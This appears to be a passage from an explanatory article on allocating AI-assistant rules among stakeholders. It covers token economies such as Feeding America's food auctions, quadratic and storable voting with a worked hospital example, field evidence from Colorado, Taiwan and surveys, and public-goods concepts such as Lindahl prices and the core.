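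The largest well-documented case is Feeding America, a US charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered truckloads to the food bank at the top of a queue, which had four to six hours to accept. A refusal counted against the food bank as if it had taken the food. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, so it once offered potatoes to Idaho's food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

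*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the replacement, which Prendergast helped design. Some food banks were wary of it. One director on the design committee told him, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The committee rejected real money because it would have favored food banks with rich donors. Instead, each food bank received tokens of an artificial currency, called *shares*, in proportion to a measure of poverty in its area.

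Food banks submit sealed bids twice each weekday for about 50 truckloads a day. The highest bidder pays its bid. Prendergast wanted winners to pay only the second-highest bid, which would have reduced strategic bidding, but the others preferred a rule that everyone could understand. Every night, Feeding America returns the day's spending to all the food banks according to need, which makes this a karma scheme, though it isn't called one. Bids can go as low as −2,000 shares, so food banks can earn shares by taking unpopular loads.

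Many of the details protect small food banks, which may have only a handful of staff:

- Feeding America lists the food at least two hours before bidding closes. Since bids are sealed, a large food bank gains nothing by having someone watch the auction and outbid others at the last minute.
- Small food banks can bid jointly and split a truckload.
- They can describe their needs to a Feeding America employee, who bids for them.
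- Food banks with below-median need, which tend to be the small ones, can borrow shares without interest to buy an expensive load. They repay the loan with at least half of the shares they receive each night.
- Any food bank can ask a committee of three food bank directors for extra shares, for instance after a big local employer closes.

The committee also spent a lot of time on the supply of shares. Nightly redistribution keeps the total constant in the short run, and if the amount of food rises by 5%, so does the number of shares. This helps keep prices steady, so food banks can use past prices to decide what to bid. Some food banks get so many local donations that they don't need to bid, so they stop receiving shares once their balance reaches a certain level, according to Conversable Economist's *How Food Banks Use Markets* (2017).

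Under the new system, food banks could get seven pounds of cheaper food, such as snacks, for the price of one pound of cereal or meat, according to the American Economic Association's summary of Prendergast's article. Food banks that were short of everything could buy in bulk, while those with plenty of staples could save up for what they lacked. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) found that small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He estimates that the reallocation made the food 21% more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year, and that collecting food closer to home saved another $16 million.

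Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, from a base of 200–220 million a year under the queue. Donors would plausibly give more when someone collects their surplus quickly, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase the auctions caused. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) describes the system as still running two auctions a day.

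Feeding America shows that a token economy can run for two decades, and that budgets can be based on need instead of being equal. But food banks bid on familiar goods every weekday and can learn from a long record of prices. An AI developer that auctioned one test slot a month would take four years to match the number of truckloads Feeding America auctions in a day.

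## How quadratic voting prices influence

A rule for the hospital's AI assistant binds all four groups, so the organizer can't sell it to just one of them, as with a truckload that food banks bid for. The organizer has to price votes instead.

### One token per vote

The simplest price is one token per vote. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposed such a scheme for committees like the governing council of the European Central Bank. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can save it, so a member who abstains in January can cast two votes in February.

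In Casella's smallest example, two members decide two proposals, one after the other. If the strength of their preferences is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, a member does best to use her first vote only when her preference on the first proposal is at least 1/2. Under ordinary voting, with a coin toss for ties, she would get her way 75% of the time. When votes can be saved, this rises to 87.5% on a first proposal she cares about strongly and falls to 62.5% on one she cares about weakly. If later decisions count as much as earlier ones, any cutoff between the extremes beats ordinary voting, even if it isn't the best one.

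Casella found cases where storing votes does harm in groups with more members, but thinks it should usually help if the group is large enough, meets often enough or is not too polarized. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that people cast more votes when they cared more. The numbers they cast didn't exactly match the theory, but the overall benefit was very close to the prediction.

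A flat price works less well when people divide a budget among several questions. Suppose winning on the hospital's four rules is worth 90, 30, 30 and 10 to the patients, and one more vote is equally likely to decide any of them. A token does three times as much good on rule 1 as on rule 2, however many tokens the patients have already put on rule 1, so they should put all 100 there. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) notes that ordinary point voting almost always leads voters to concentrate their points this way. In a committee of four groups, the patients might stop adding tokens to rule 1 once they were sure of winning it, but the organizer would still learn little about their views on the other rules.

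Selling votes for money at a flat price causes the same problem between people. In an example from The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), casting a vote is worth $2 to one person and $4 to another. At $3 a vote, the second person may buy many votes and the first will buy none, although the second cares only twice as much.

### Why the price rises with the square

Under quadratic voting, each additional vote on a question costs more than the one before. The second costs 3 tokens and the ninth costs 17. For someone who has already cast v votes, a small increase costs about 2v tokens per vote.

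If the patients put everything on rule 1, they would pay about 20 tokens per vote at the end, while the first fraction of a vote on rule 2 would cost almost nothing. They gain by moving tokens until the last token does the same amount of good on every rule. Write u_k for the value of winning on question k (negative if the group is against it), v_k for the votes cast on it, and p for the chance that one more vote decides it. The best plan makes

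p × u_k / (2v_k)

the same for every question, so votes have to be proportional to values. The squares of the votes must also add up to the budget B, which gives

v_k = √B × u_k / √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + u₄²).

The last square root is the length of the vector of values. For the patients, it is √(8,100 + 900 + 900 + 100) = 100, so with B = 100 they cast 9, 3, 3 and 1 votes.

Other prices distort this. The table shows what happens if a group cares three times as much about one question as about another.

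| Price of v votes | Votes on the question it cares about more |
|---|---|
| v | All of them |
| v to the power 1.5 | 9 times as many |
| v² | 3 times as many |
| v³ | 1.7 times as many |
| v to a very high power | About the same number |

If the price of extra votes rises very steeply, people buy about one vote per question, as in ordinary voting. A flat price per vote lets whoever cares most dictate the result. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proved that only a quadratic price makes the side with more at stake win regardless of how much each voter values the outcome. The proof assumes that all voters agree on the chance that one more vote will change the result.

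### The hospital's four rules

Suppose the other three groups also divide their tokens according to the formula.

| Group | Rule 1: early test results | Rule 2: plain language | Rule 3: naming sources | Rule 4: outside providers | Tokens spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | +9 | +3 | +3 | +1 | 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 |
| Nurses | −3 | +9 | +1 | −3 | 9 + 81 + 1 + 9 |
| Doctors | −3 | −1 | +9 | +3 | 9 + 1 + 81 + 9 |
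| Administrators | −1 | −3 | +3 | −9 | 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 |
| **Total** | **+2** | **+8** | **+16** | **−8** | |

Rules 1, 2 and 3 pass, and rule 4 fails. With one vote per group, rule 1 would have lost three to one, and rules 2 and 4 would have tied.

If each vote cost one token, each group would spend all its tokens on the rule it cared about most and get its way there. This happens to give the same four results, but the votes would not show the opposition to rule 1. Suppose the administrators opposed that rule more strongly and cast −4, −2, +4 and −8 votes. Under quadratic voting, rule 1 would then fail by 10 votes to 9. At a flat price, the administrators would still spend all their tokens against rule 4, and rule 1 would pass unopposed.

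It is debatable whether rule 1 *should* pass with three of the four groups against it. In its favor, those three groups together spend only 19 tokens against it, while the patients spend 81 for it. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) describes the "Problem of Intensity" as how to treat everyone equally while letting an intense minority win only if the majority's preferences are weak. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) found that storable votes roughly achieve this, and that total benefit falls little or even rises. The patients are also a minority only if the hospital counts groups rather than people, since there are 900 patients and 200 staff.

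Quadratic voting can also let a minority win when the majority has more to lose. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* reports that this happened more often under quadratic voting than under storable votes in simulations based on Californians' views of four ballot initiatives, although average welfare was higher under quadratic voting.

More seriously, votes measure how much people care, not whether they are right. The doctors may oppose rule 1 because they have seen patients misread biopsy reports. According to *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, quadratic voting can do worse than a flat price when voters lack full information, because the rising price can discourage better-informed voters from acting on what they know. If the doctors' objection is about safety, the hospital should probably investigate it before the vote. Otherwise the doctors' knowledge gets only 9 tokens' worth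 of weight because they care more about something else.

### Where the idea came from

Tideman and Plassmann trace quadratic voting to a principle from William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions, that people should pay the cost their choices impose on others. Edward Clarke applied this principle to collective decisions in 1971. Under his scheme, citizens state how much money a policy is worth to them. A citizen pays only if her statement changes the result, and her payment equals the net loss that the change causes everyone else.

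The expected size of that payment grows with the square of the value a citizen states. Suppose she states a value of X dollars for a policy. She changes the result only if the others oppose the policy by a margin smaller than X, and their loss then equals that margin. In a large population, all such margins are about equally likely. Doubling X therefore doubles both her chance of changing the result and the average loss when she does, so the expected loss to the others quadruples.

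Theodore Groves and John Ledyard seem to have been the first to propose quadratic prices for collective decisions, in 1977. They wanted to set the quantity of public goods, such as parks, and assumed that people know one another's preferences. Hylland and Zeckhauser, who also designed the pseudo-market, soon wrote a paper on public goods in which they replaced money with a fixed budget of points. A person's influence on the quantity of each good was the square root of the points she spent on it.

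The hospital could use this method for numerical settings. Suppose the organizer starts with a 48-hour delay before patients see test results and a 200-word limit on answers. Each group requests changes whose squares add up to at most 100, so the patients could ask for a delay 8 hours shorter and a limit 6 words higher. The organizer adds up all the requests, announces the new settings and asks again, until the requests cancel out. This takes several rounds because the changes each group wants depend on the current settings.

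Glen Weyl adapted quadratic prices to yes/no decisions in 2012. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently designed a similar scheme, but it requires the organizer to know how widely voters' values vary. Weyl's version doesn't require this, though he at first only conjectured that it would lead to efficient decisions.

### The efficiency theorem

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) models N voters who choose between two options and pay for votes in money. Each voter knows how much money the decision is worth to her, but only the distribution of other people's values. These values are bounded and independent of one another. The paper proves that as N grows, the expected loss from choosing the wrong option shrinks to zero in every equilibrium where people with the same values vote the same way.

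This would follow immediately if everyone had the same chance of being decisive, since each person's votes would be proportional to her value, but Lalley and Weyl show that the chances differ slightly. Suppose most of the value is on the yes side. If everyone were sure that yes would win, hardly anyone would buy votes, and a single opponent could buy the election cheaply. In equilibrium, the yes side buys just enough votes that only the most extreme opponents would find it worthwhile to buy the election. The chance that such an opponent exists shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as does the number of votes a typical person buys.

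Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that real voters would behave like this. They expect social and psychological forces to determine most of what people do, because the equilibrium requires such refined calculations. This seems a fair objection to the theorem as a prediction of behavior, since it is hard to imagine a typical voter in a city of a million people bothering to buy roughly a millionth of a vote, as the theorem implies they would.

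The result also depends on three conditions. Voters must pay with money or something else they would rather keep. There must be many voters, whereas the hospital has four groups. Lalley and Weyl cite calculations for smaller populations in which the loss is rarely more than a few percentage points, but those voters still pay with money. Voters must also act independently, because a group that pools its spending can buy votes more cheaply.

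Quadratic pricing also extends beyond yes/no questions. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes work by Eguia and colleagues in which quadratic payments again bring large groups close to the best outcome when they choose among many options, under some assumptions. However, *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that with several options, voters may have a reason to support a second choice more strongly than their favorite.

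### The trouble with paying in money

*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) proposed quadratic voting for democratic politics. One objection is that paid votes favor the rich. Suppose a patient and the owner of a private clinic feel equally strongly about rule 4. The patient would pay up to $20 to win and the owner up to $2,000, because the owner has far more money to spare. Under the theorem, people buy votes in proportion to what they are willing to pay, so the owner casts 100 times as many votes.

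Supporters such as Georgescu and colleagues reply that the quadratic price reduces the advantage of wealth, because a given sum buys fewer additional votes for someone who has already cast many. That is true, but the owner would willingly spend 10,000 times as much as the patient, and would still get 100 times the votes.

Another reply is that the organizer can share the payments equally among the other voters, so heavy buyers compensate everyone else. This is fairer financially, but a patient who receives a few dollars still has to live with the clinic owner's rule. Posner and Weyl argue that quadratic voting should improve equity overall. That could well be true for a minority that loses every ordinary vote, provided the minority isn't poor.

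The most convincing reply is to stop using money. Lalley and Weyl (2018) instead give each voter a stock of "voice credits", and concede that using real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal. Tideman and Plassmann point out that distributing points equally is much easier than distributing wealth fairly.

### What tokens can't show

As with scarce items, tokens don't show how much a group has at stake overall. If the nurses had three times as much at stake on every rule, they would still cast the same votes. On rule 1, the patients would gain 90, while the nurses would lose 90, the doctors 30 and the administrators 10. The rule would do more harm than good but would still pass by 2 votes.

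With money, the nurses could have bought three times as many votes and stopped it. Tideman and Plassmann make the same point about Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme. It balances benefits and costs in points, which matches balancing them in dollars only if a point is worth the same to everyone. Lalley and Weyl avoid the problem by assuming that society regards the distribution of credits as fair, so the best decision is by definition the one worth most in credits. That is a reasonable position on political equality, but it doesn't show that voting with tokens leads to the decision with the greatest total benefit.

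A stakeholder who is affected equally by every question gains nothing from being able to move tokens between questions. If all four rules matter equally to the nurses, they cast 5 votes on each, whether they care a little or a lot. A group that cares about only one rule casts 10 votes on it and can outvote the nurses on that rule.

Tokens also have no other use, which weakens the link to the theorem. People voting with money spend less as the group grows because they would rather keep it. Nobody has a reason to keep tokens that are about to expire, so everyone will spend the whole budget. If the hospital had only one rule to decide, each group would cast 10 votes for its side, and the result would be the same as with one vote per group. Georgescu and colleagues, who give what they describe as the first formal model of quadratic voting with a fixed budget, argue that the results for money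 should carry over to large groups, but their argument relies on people spending less as the group grows.

Lalley and Weyl's voters have a reason to save because they face many minor decisions. An organizer who wants tokens to work somewhat like money should therefore put many questions under one budget.

### Guessing which votes will be close

The formula assumes that one more vote is equally likely to decide any question. If voters think the chances differ, they multiply the value they place on each question by the chance that one more vote will decide it, and spend accordingly.

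In the running example, the doctors spend 81 tokens on rule 3, which would pass without their votes. If they could guess the other groups' votes, they would use the same 100 tokens to cast −6 votes on rule 1, +8 on rule 3 and none on the other two. Rule 3 would still pass, rule 1 would fail by one vote, and the other results would stay the same. The nurses could do something similar, so the proportional votes in the table are not an equilibrium. With so few groups, the outcome depends partly on how well each group guesses the others' votes.

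In large groups, mistaken guesses may do less damage. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) considers voters who misjudge their chances of being decisive by random amounts. It measures inefficiency from 0% if the group always chooses the better option to 100% if it always chooses the worse one. In an evenly balanced vote, errors with a standard deviation of half the average estimate would produce about 5% inefficiency, compared with about 10% for majority voting if values follow a bell curve. When one side is clearly ahead, overestimating these chances can even help, because ordinary voters buy more votes and make it more expensive for an extremist to take over.

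Errors that favor one side are more worrying. Supporters of the likely loser tend to expect a closer race, partly because they treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's, so they buy more votes than supporters of the favorite. Weyl found that the resulting welfare loss was at most 5% in the examples he tried. In one modeled on California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage, the loss was 4% under quadratic voting and 47% under majority voting.

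These are rough calculations, not full proofs. Weyl is at least 90% confident in the firmer results and about 75% confident in the others. He considers it unrealistic that people with certain views would misjudge their chances more than others, and mostly sets that possibility aside. But it seems realistic enough for AI, where some groups can afford better advice than others.

### Who writes the questions

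Whoever writes the questions can change the result even if every group's preferences stay the same. Suppose the hospital splits rule 2 into eight questions, one for each type of document, and each is worth an eighth as much to every group as the original. The first few votes on each question cost few tokens, so the nurses need only about 35 tokens for plain language instead of 81. They move some of the savings to rule 1 and cast 5.6 votes against it instead of 3. The other groups' votes barely change. All eight plain-language rules pass, but rule 1 now fails by about 0.2 votes.

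An opponent of rule 1 could also add a decoy. Suppose the administrators propose that the assistant should refuse to discuss complaints. The patients hate this as much as they want early test results, and nobody else cares. The patients have to divide their tokens between opposing the decoy and supporting rule 1, so their votes for rule 1 drop from 9 to 6.7, and it loses to the 7 votes against. The decoy fails too, but the administrators didn't have to spend any tokens on it.

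Charging for proposals would not necessarily prevent this. If the administrators had to pay 20 tokens to add a question, they would have enough left to cast 0.9 votes against rule 1, and the rule would still fail. To prevent this, the fee would have to take more than half their budget. Requiring a second group to support each new question wouldn't help here, because the nurses and the doctors also oppose rule 1 and would gain from the decoy.

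Control over the *order* of questions may matter less. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied storable votes, a system that gives each committee member one ordinary vote on each proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any of them. In experiments where one member chose the order, storable votes performed about as well relative to majority voting as they had before.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of a losing option doesn't change the winner under quadratic voting if voters leave their votes on the other options unchanged. A group that has already spent its whole budget can't vote on the copy without taking tokens from another option, so the proof doesn't show that quadratic voting prevents splitting in that case.

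Splitting questions and adding decoys would be less of a problem if voters spent money, because they could spend more when more questions came up. With a fixed budget, tokens spent on one question can't be spent on another, so the organizer should settle the list of questions before anyone spends tokens, and preferably before anyone knows how the groups will vote. Deciding what counts as one question will still take judgment. Eight types of document may raise eight different issues, since plain language is more useful in a discharge letter than in a referral between doctors.

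## Quadratic voting in practice

Legislators, members of the public and survey respondents have all used quadratic voting with tokens. In most of these cases the results were only advisory, so there is more evidence about how people use the rule than about whether it leads to better decisions.

### Ranking bills in Colorado

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives first used quadratic voting in 2019, to rank bills that needed funding. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had voted for 15 bills, but so many bills got similar totals that the vote did little to rank them. Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, replaced the 15 votes with tokens. Members voted anonymously, and a computer did most of the arithmetic. The Sun illustrated the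 system with a budget of 25 tokens.

Hansen said the new ranking was much clearer. A bill on the gender pay gap came first, and health care bills took five of the top ten places. But the ranking wasn't binding, and party leaders still funded some bills near the bottom, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. Hansen thought many of the bills would have received money under any procedure.

Democrats in the state Senate ranked their favorite bills that year without using tokens. Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart there, thought this was simpler and led to a similar outcome. The two lists are hard to compare because House members mostly chose bills that started in the House, possibly because they knew them better. The comparison with 2018 is also imperfect because members then couldn't put extra votes on a bill. The clearer ranking may therefore show the benefit of letting people concentrate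 their votes rather than the benefit of the quadratic price.

By 2022, according to Hansen, the practice had spread to all Democrats in the legislature. *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), an investigation by the local radio station KUNC, found that party leaders were refusing to publish the results. Kerry Donovan, a Democratic senator, blamed the poll for the failure of her bill to spend $3 million a year on investigating wildfires. It had passed the Senate unanimously and then stalled in the House. Donovan also said that lobbyists knew when the poll took place and emailed members just beforehand. Hansen defended the secrecy, saying it protected members from pressure by their colleagues.

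A lawsuit ended the secret poll. RadicalxChange, the nonprofit that ran it, destroyed the individual ballots after adding them up. The Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) held that this broke the state's open meetings law, but that legislators could lawfully use quadratic voting if they did it openly. They instead switched to picking a limited number of bills on an online form, with each member's picks visible to the public, as KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) describes. The Senate president called the result "simply a data point". A bill for an "In God We Trust" license plate had become law the year before despite ranking at the bottom.

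The dispute matters for any scheme where representatives hold the tokens. If one nurse spends 100 tokens for all the hospital's nurses, they need to know how she spent them, just as Colorado's voters needed to know how their representatives spent theirs. Publishing her votes also lets a lobbyist see whether his emails worked.

### Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon

Taiwan's government holds a yearly competition, the Presidential Hackathon, for projects that address public problems. Audrey Tang, who helped introduce quadratic voting there, was also on RadicalxChange's board. In Tang's account, the public votes online, a panel votes in person, and together they choose five teams a year. The winners receive a trophy from the president.

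More than 10,000 people voted online in Taiwan's competition in 2020 (Taiwan Today, 2020), far more than in the Colorado poll, and the vote helps choose the winners. But there seems to be no published comparison with the teams that one vote per person would have picked. The voters also chose to take part, and some presumably knew the contestants. Taiwan's experience mainly shows that a government can get thousands of people to use quadratic voting.

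### A pilot in Brisbane

In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias studied whether politicians pay more attention to a survey if it uses quadratic voting. They surveyed residents of Gabba Ward in Brisbane, Australia, about ten policy questions. Some residents bought votes with tokens, and others used a *Likert scale*, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". City councilors received a summary of one kind or the other, chosen at random, and could still vote as they liked.

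The type of summary made no detectable difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, an issue with 0.10 more support among residents had about 0.07 more among councilors in both groups (the slopes were 0.74 for quadratic voting and 0.71 for the Likert scale).

With about 25 councilors, the pilot could have detected only a large difference. It also can't show that either summary influenced anyone, because every councilor in the comparison was assigned one, and residents and councilors may already have agreed. Most of the councilors represented other wards, and Bassetti and colleagues note that party leaders may decide how councilors vote. Their paper doesn't report how many residents took part, and it describes the random assignment as by person in one place and by suburb in another.

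### Tokens compared with rating scales

Larger experiments have tested whether tokens measure the strength of people's opinions better than a rating scale. No decision depended on these surveys, so the researchers compared people's answers with what they did afterwards.

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn et al., 2017) surveyed about 3,200 registered US voters on ten policies, such as background checks for gun buyers. One group rated the policies on a seven-point Likert scale, one had 100 tokens to spend on votes for or against them, and one did both. The survey then asked which issues people wanted more information on so that they could take action.

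On average, the two formats did equally well. People who gave the strongest favorable answer on the Likert scale asked for information 42.3% of the time, compared with 42.8% for people who cast three or more votes in favor. But the votes also distinguished people within that second group, as those who cast exactly three asked less often than the average and those who cast four or more asked more often.

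This makes sense given the prices. Three votes on each of the ten questions cost 90 tokens, so someone who spreads her budget evenly casts about three on each. Only a fourth vote on a question shows that she cares more about it than about the rest.

Asking for information takes almost no effort, so Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten used more demanding measures in *Who cares?*. In 2018 they surveyed 3,551 US citizens on ten issues, again giving respondents in the quadratic group 100 tokens. Respondents could donate part of a $100 prize they might win to a group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could write to their senators about real bills. They also decided how much of another possible prize to give to a stranger. They then learned that the stranger supported immigration and opposed gun control, and could change the gift.

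The table compares people at opposite ends of each scale or, for the letters, people with the strongest and weakest opinions. It shows how much wider the gap in their behavior was under quadratic voting than on the Likert scale.

| Behavior | Extra gap, in standard deviations | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.59 | $20 |
| Donation on immigration | 0.37 | $11 |
| Length of letter on abortion | 0.68 | 61 characters |
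| Length of letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 | 4 characters |
| Dollars taken back from the stranger | 0.46 | $6 |
| Share of the gift taken back | 0.98 | 37 percentage points |

The results for the minimum wage and for dollars taken back could easily be due to chance, but the other four are fairly clear. Rules on research funding later blocked the donations, but respondents didn't know this would happen when they made their choices, so it shouldn't affect the results.

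Part of the advantage may come from how Cavaillé and colleagues measured it. The top of their quadratic scale is seven votes, which cost 49 tokens, so only people who spent about half their budget on one issue reached it. The top of the Likert scale includes everyone who chose the strongest answer. Comparing people at the two ends of each scale should therefore show a wider gap under quadratic voting, even if the votes predict a typical person's behavior no better than Likert answers do. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise grew along with the signal.

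A third group used the Likert scale and also rated how important each issue was to them personally. Quadratic voting clearly beat this combination only for the gun control donation. A hospital that only wanted to survey its patients could probably add an importance question and skip the tokens. It would still need the tokens if the answers decided the rules, because patients could then gain by exaggerating. Respondents in these experiments had little to gain by exaggerating, so the experiments didn't test how well a budget discourages it, which is the main reason to have one.

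They also don't show whether the price has to be quadratic. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest testing a flat price per vote, since the benefit might come from making people consider all the issues together.

The size of the budget may matter too. *"I can show what I really like."* (Cheng et al., 2021) also compared quadratic voting with a Likert scale. According to a summary by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), the study measured behavior by how people donated money from a possible $35 prize. Votes matched the donations more closely than Likert answers did, and larger budgets worked better. A small budget forces people to round their votes. With 4 tokens, someone can cast two votes on one issue or one vote on each of four, but not two on one issue and one on another.

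### Four California propositions

None of these surveys compared the winners with those under majority rule. Casella and Sanchez made that comparison using four propositions that campaigners were preparing for California's 2016 ballot. The propositions covered bilingual education, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bond issues.

Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone first voted normally and divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each one was. Half of them then used storable votes, in the version with a single bonus vote. The other half used a simplified version of quadratic voting. Instead of a budget, they chose one of four packages:

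- four votes worth 1 each
- three votes worth 1.2 each
- two votes worth 1.5 each
- one vote worth 2

These values are close to what a voter could buy by splitting 4 tokens evenly among the propositions she chose. Two votes, for example, would be worth √2, or about 1.41, each. To encourage people to choose seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organization supporting each proposition that passed.

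Both systems produced the same four results as majority voting. The immigration proposition nearly passed under quadratic voting, losing 124.6 to 124.4, compared with 136 votes to 130 under majority voting.

Four results are too few to show how often the systems would differ, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates by drawing repeatedly from the people in their samples. The table combines both samples and averages over three assumptions about how people vote. In the second row, 0% means deciding at random and 100% means always choosing the side with more points.

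| | Quadratic voting | Storable votes | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations where a minority won at least one proposition | 34% | 18% | None |
| Share of the possible benefit achieved | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| Simulations with a minority win that reduced total benefit | 13% of those with a minority win | 14% of those with a minority win | None |

The differences in the second row are too small to be statistically reliable. Harmful minority wins were more common under quadratic voting in some simulations, but those simulations used a separate sample for each system. The gap nearly disappears when both systems use the same people.

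Voters' mistakes matter more. If everyone used quadratic voting as the theory recommends, only 3% of minority wins in the simulations would reduce total benefit. When Casella and Sanchez used people's actual choices, from the quadratic sample alone, the figure was 36%. The two figures come from different sets of people, so the exact difference isn't meaningful, but a rule that works well in theory can clearly do worse with real voters.

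### What people do with the rule

The most common mistake in California was concentrating votes too much. 40% of people chose the single heaviest vote, but only 24% should have, given the importance they assigned to the propositions. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting did better if everyone also had one ordinary vote on each proposition. The hospital could do the same by giving each group one free vote per rule and letting it buy more with tokens.

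Votes were less concentrated in the US surveys. Cavaillé and colleagues found that few people cast more than seven votes on an issue, although they could have cast ten. The format may explain some of the difference, since their respondents saw ten issues on one screen with a running balance and could keep adjusting their votes, whereas the Californians had to pick a package before assigning theirs.

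People seem to adjust their answers when they can. In the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, the average person revised 35% of their answers under quadratic voting and 8% on the Likert scale. Many also tried to use every token. Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue, possibly because they spent their last tokens on questions they had no opinion about. In a binding vote, votes bought with leftover tokens could tip a close decision. An organizer could avoid this by allowing fractional votes or letting people save unspent tokens.

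Evidence on whether people understand the rule is mostly indirect. In both US surveys, a 90-second video was enough for most respondents to finish. In Quarfoot and colleagues' survey, 65% of the quadratic group and 68% of the Likert group finished. Cavaillé and colleagues found a larger difference in dropout, 6% against 1%. People also liked the token survey slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5, and some complained that the budget kept them from saying how they felt.

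People can finish a survey without understanding the prices. Even in Colorado, some legislators "had to remind themselves what a square was", according to Hansen. RadicalxChange promotes quadratic voting, but after a pilot in Harlem, where residents voted on local spending, its *Quadratic Voting in New York City* concluded that voters needed more education. It advised treating results as potentially unrepresentative until the organizers are confident that the whole public understands the procedure. This matters for a hospital because the patients who struggle most with the form may also be the ones who most need plain language.

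There is little evidence on strategic voting, and the best example comes from Colorado. Proposals to legalize sports betting and to end certain taxpayer refunds were among the most important of the 2019 session, but they received relatively few votes. Hansen believed that members saved their tokens because they expected party leaders to fund these proposals anyway. Their strategy did no harm because the leaders could correct the ranking, but nobody could correct the result of a binding vote.

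Survey respondents had little reason to cheat and none to guess what others would do. By contrast, lobbyists soon learned when to send their emails about the Colorado poll, which helped decide how to spend tens of millions of dollars.

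## Free-riding and fair shares in shared decisions

Colorado's legislators seem to have held back tokens from the sports betting bill because they expected it to be funded anyway. Economists call it *free-riding* when people understate their interest in a shared outcome so that others pay for it. Free-riding is hard to avoid when people use tokens to decide a model's general behavior, because a group that spends nothing on plain language still gets it if others spend their tokens on it.

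Suppose a plain-language rule is worth 0.6 tokens to the patients and 0.6 to the nurses. The organizer adopts the rule if their reported values add up to at least 1, and splits its cost of one token between them in proportion to their reports.

| Patients report | Nurses report | Result | Patients pay | Nurses pay | Patients gain | Nurses gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Passes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
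| 0.4 | 0.6 | Passes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the patients report 0.4, they still get the rule and have 0.1 more to spend on something else. If both groups try this, they lose a rule they both want.

### Personal prices

In a market for scarce items, buyers all face the same price and choose how much to buy. Everyone gets the same amount of a shared good, so its price has to differ from person to person. In 1919, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed giving each person their own price, now called a *Lindahl price*, set so that everyone wants the same amount of the good and the payments cover its cost.

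Suppose engineers can improve the assistant's explanations at a cost of 6 tokens an hour. After *h* hours of work, one more hour is worth 9 − *h* tokens to the patients and 5 − *h* to the doctors. The two values add up to the hourly cost when *h* is 4. If the patients pay 5 tokens an hour and the doctors pay 1, both groups want four hours of work.

To set these prices, the organizer must know what the work is worth to each group, and both groups have a reason to lie. If the doctors claim that another hour is worth only 3 − h to them, the organizer buys three hours and charges them nothing. They get one less hour of work but save 4 tokens, so they end up 2.5 tokens better off.

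### The core

Even if nobody lies, an organizer needs a way to judge whether an outcome gives each group enough influence. One standard is whether the outcome is in the *core*, meaning that no group could make all its members better off by using only its own share. Duncan Foley proved in 1970 that, under standard assumptions, Lindahl prices lead to an outcome in the core.

Suppose the hospital can afford ten of twenty equally expensive improvements to its assistant. 70% of voters want the ten that would help patients at home, and 30% want the ten that would help staff on the wards. If the hospital funds the improvements with the most votes, it funds all ten for patients at home and the minority gets nothing. But the minority's 30% of the tokens would pay for three ward improvements, so this outcome is not in the core.

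A split of seven home improvements and three ward improvements would be in the core. Neither side could buy more with its own tokens. A mixed group would need at least eight home improvements and four ward improvements to make all its members better off, and the budget covers only ten in total.

The core gives a precise meaning to the idea that x% of the stakeholders should influence x% of the decisions. It also protects groups that the organizer never thought of. If some night nurses and some deaf patients both want text alerts, they count as a group without anyone having to define them as one. But the core does little for people who agree on nothing, however many of them there are.

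### Reaching the core with token budgets

*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a token scheme that comes fairly close to the core even though each participant acts only in its own interest. One of its examples is a telescope whose data several research groups want at the same time.

The hospital could use the scheme to decide which new features engineers build for the assistant. Suppose one proposal comes up each week for 80 weeks, and the engineers have time to build 40 of them.

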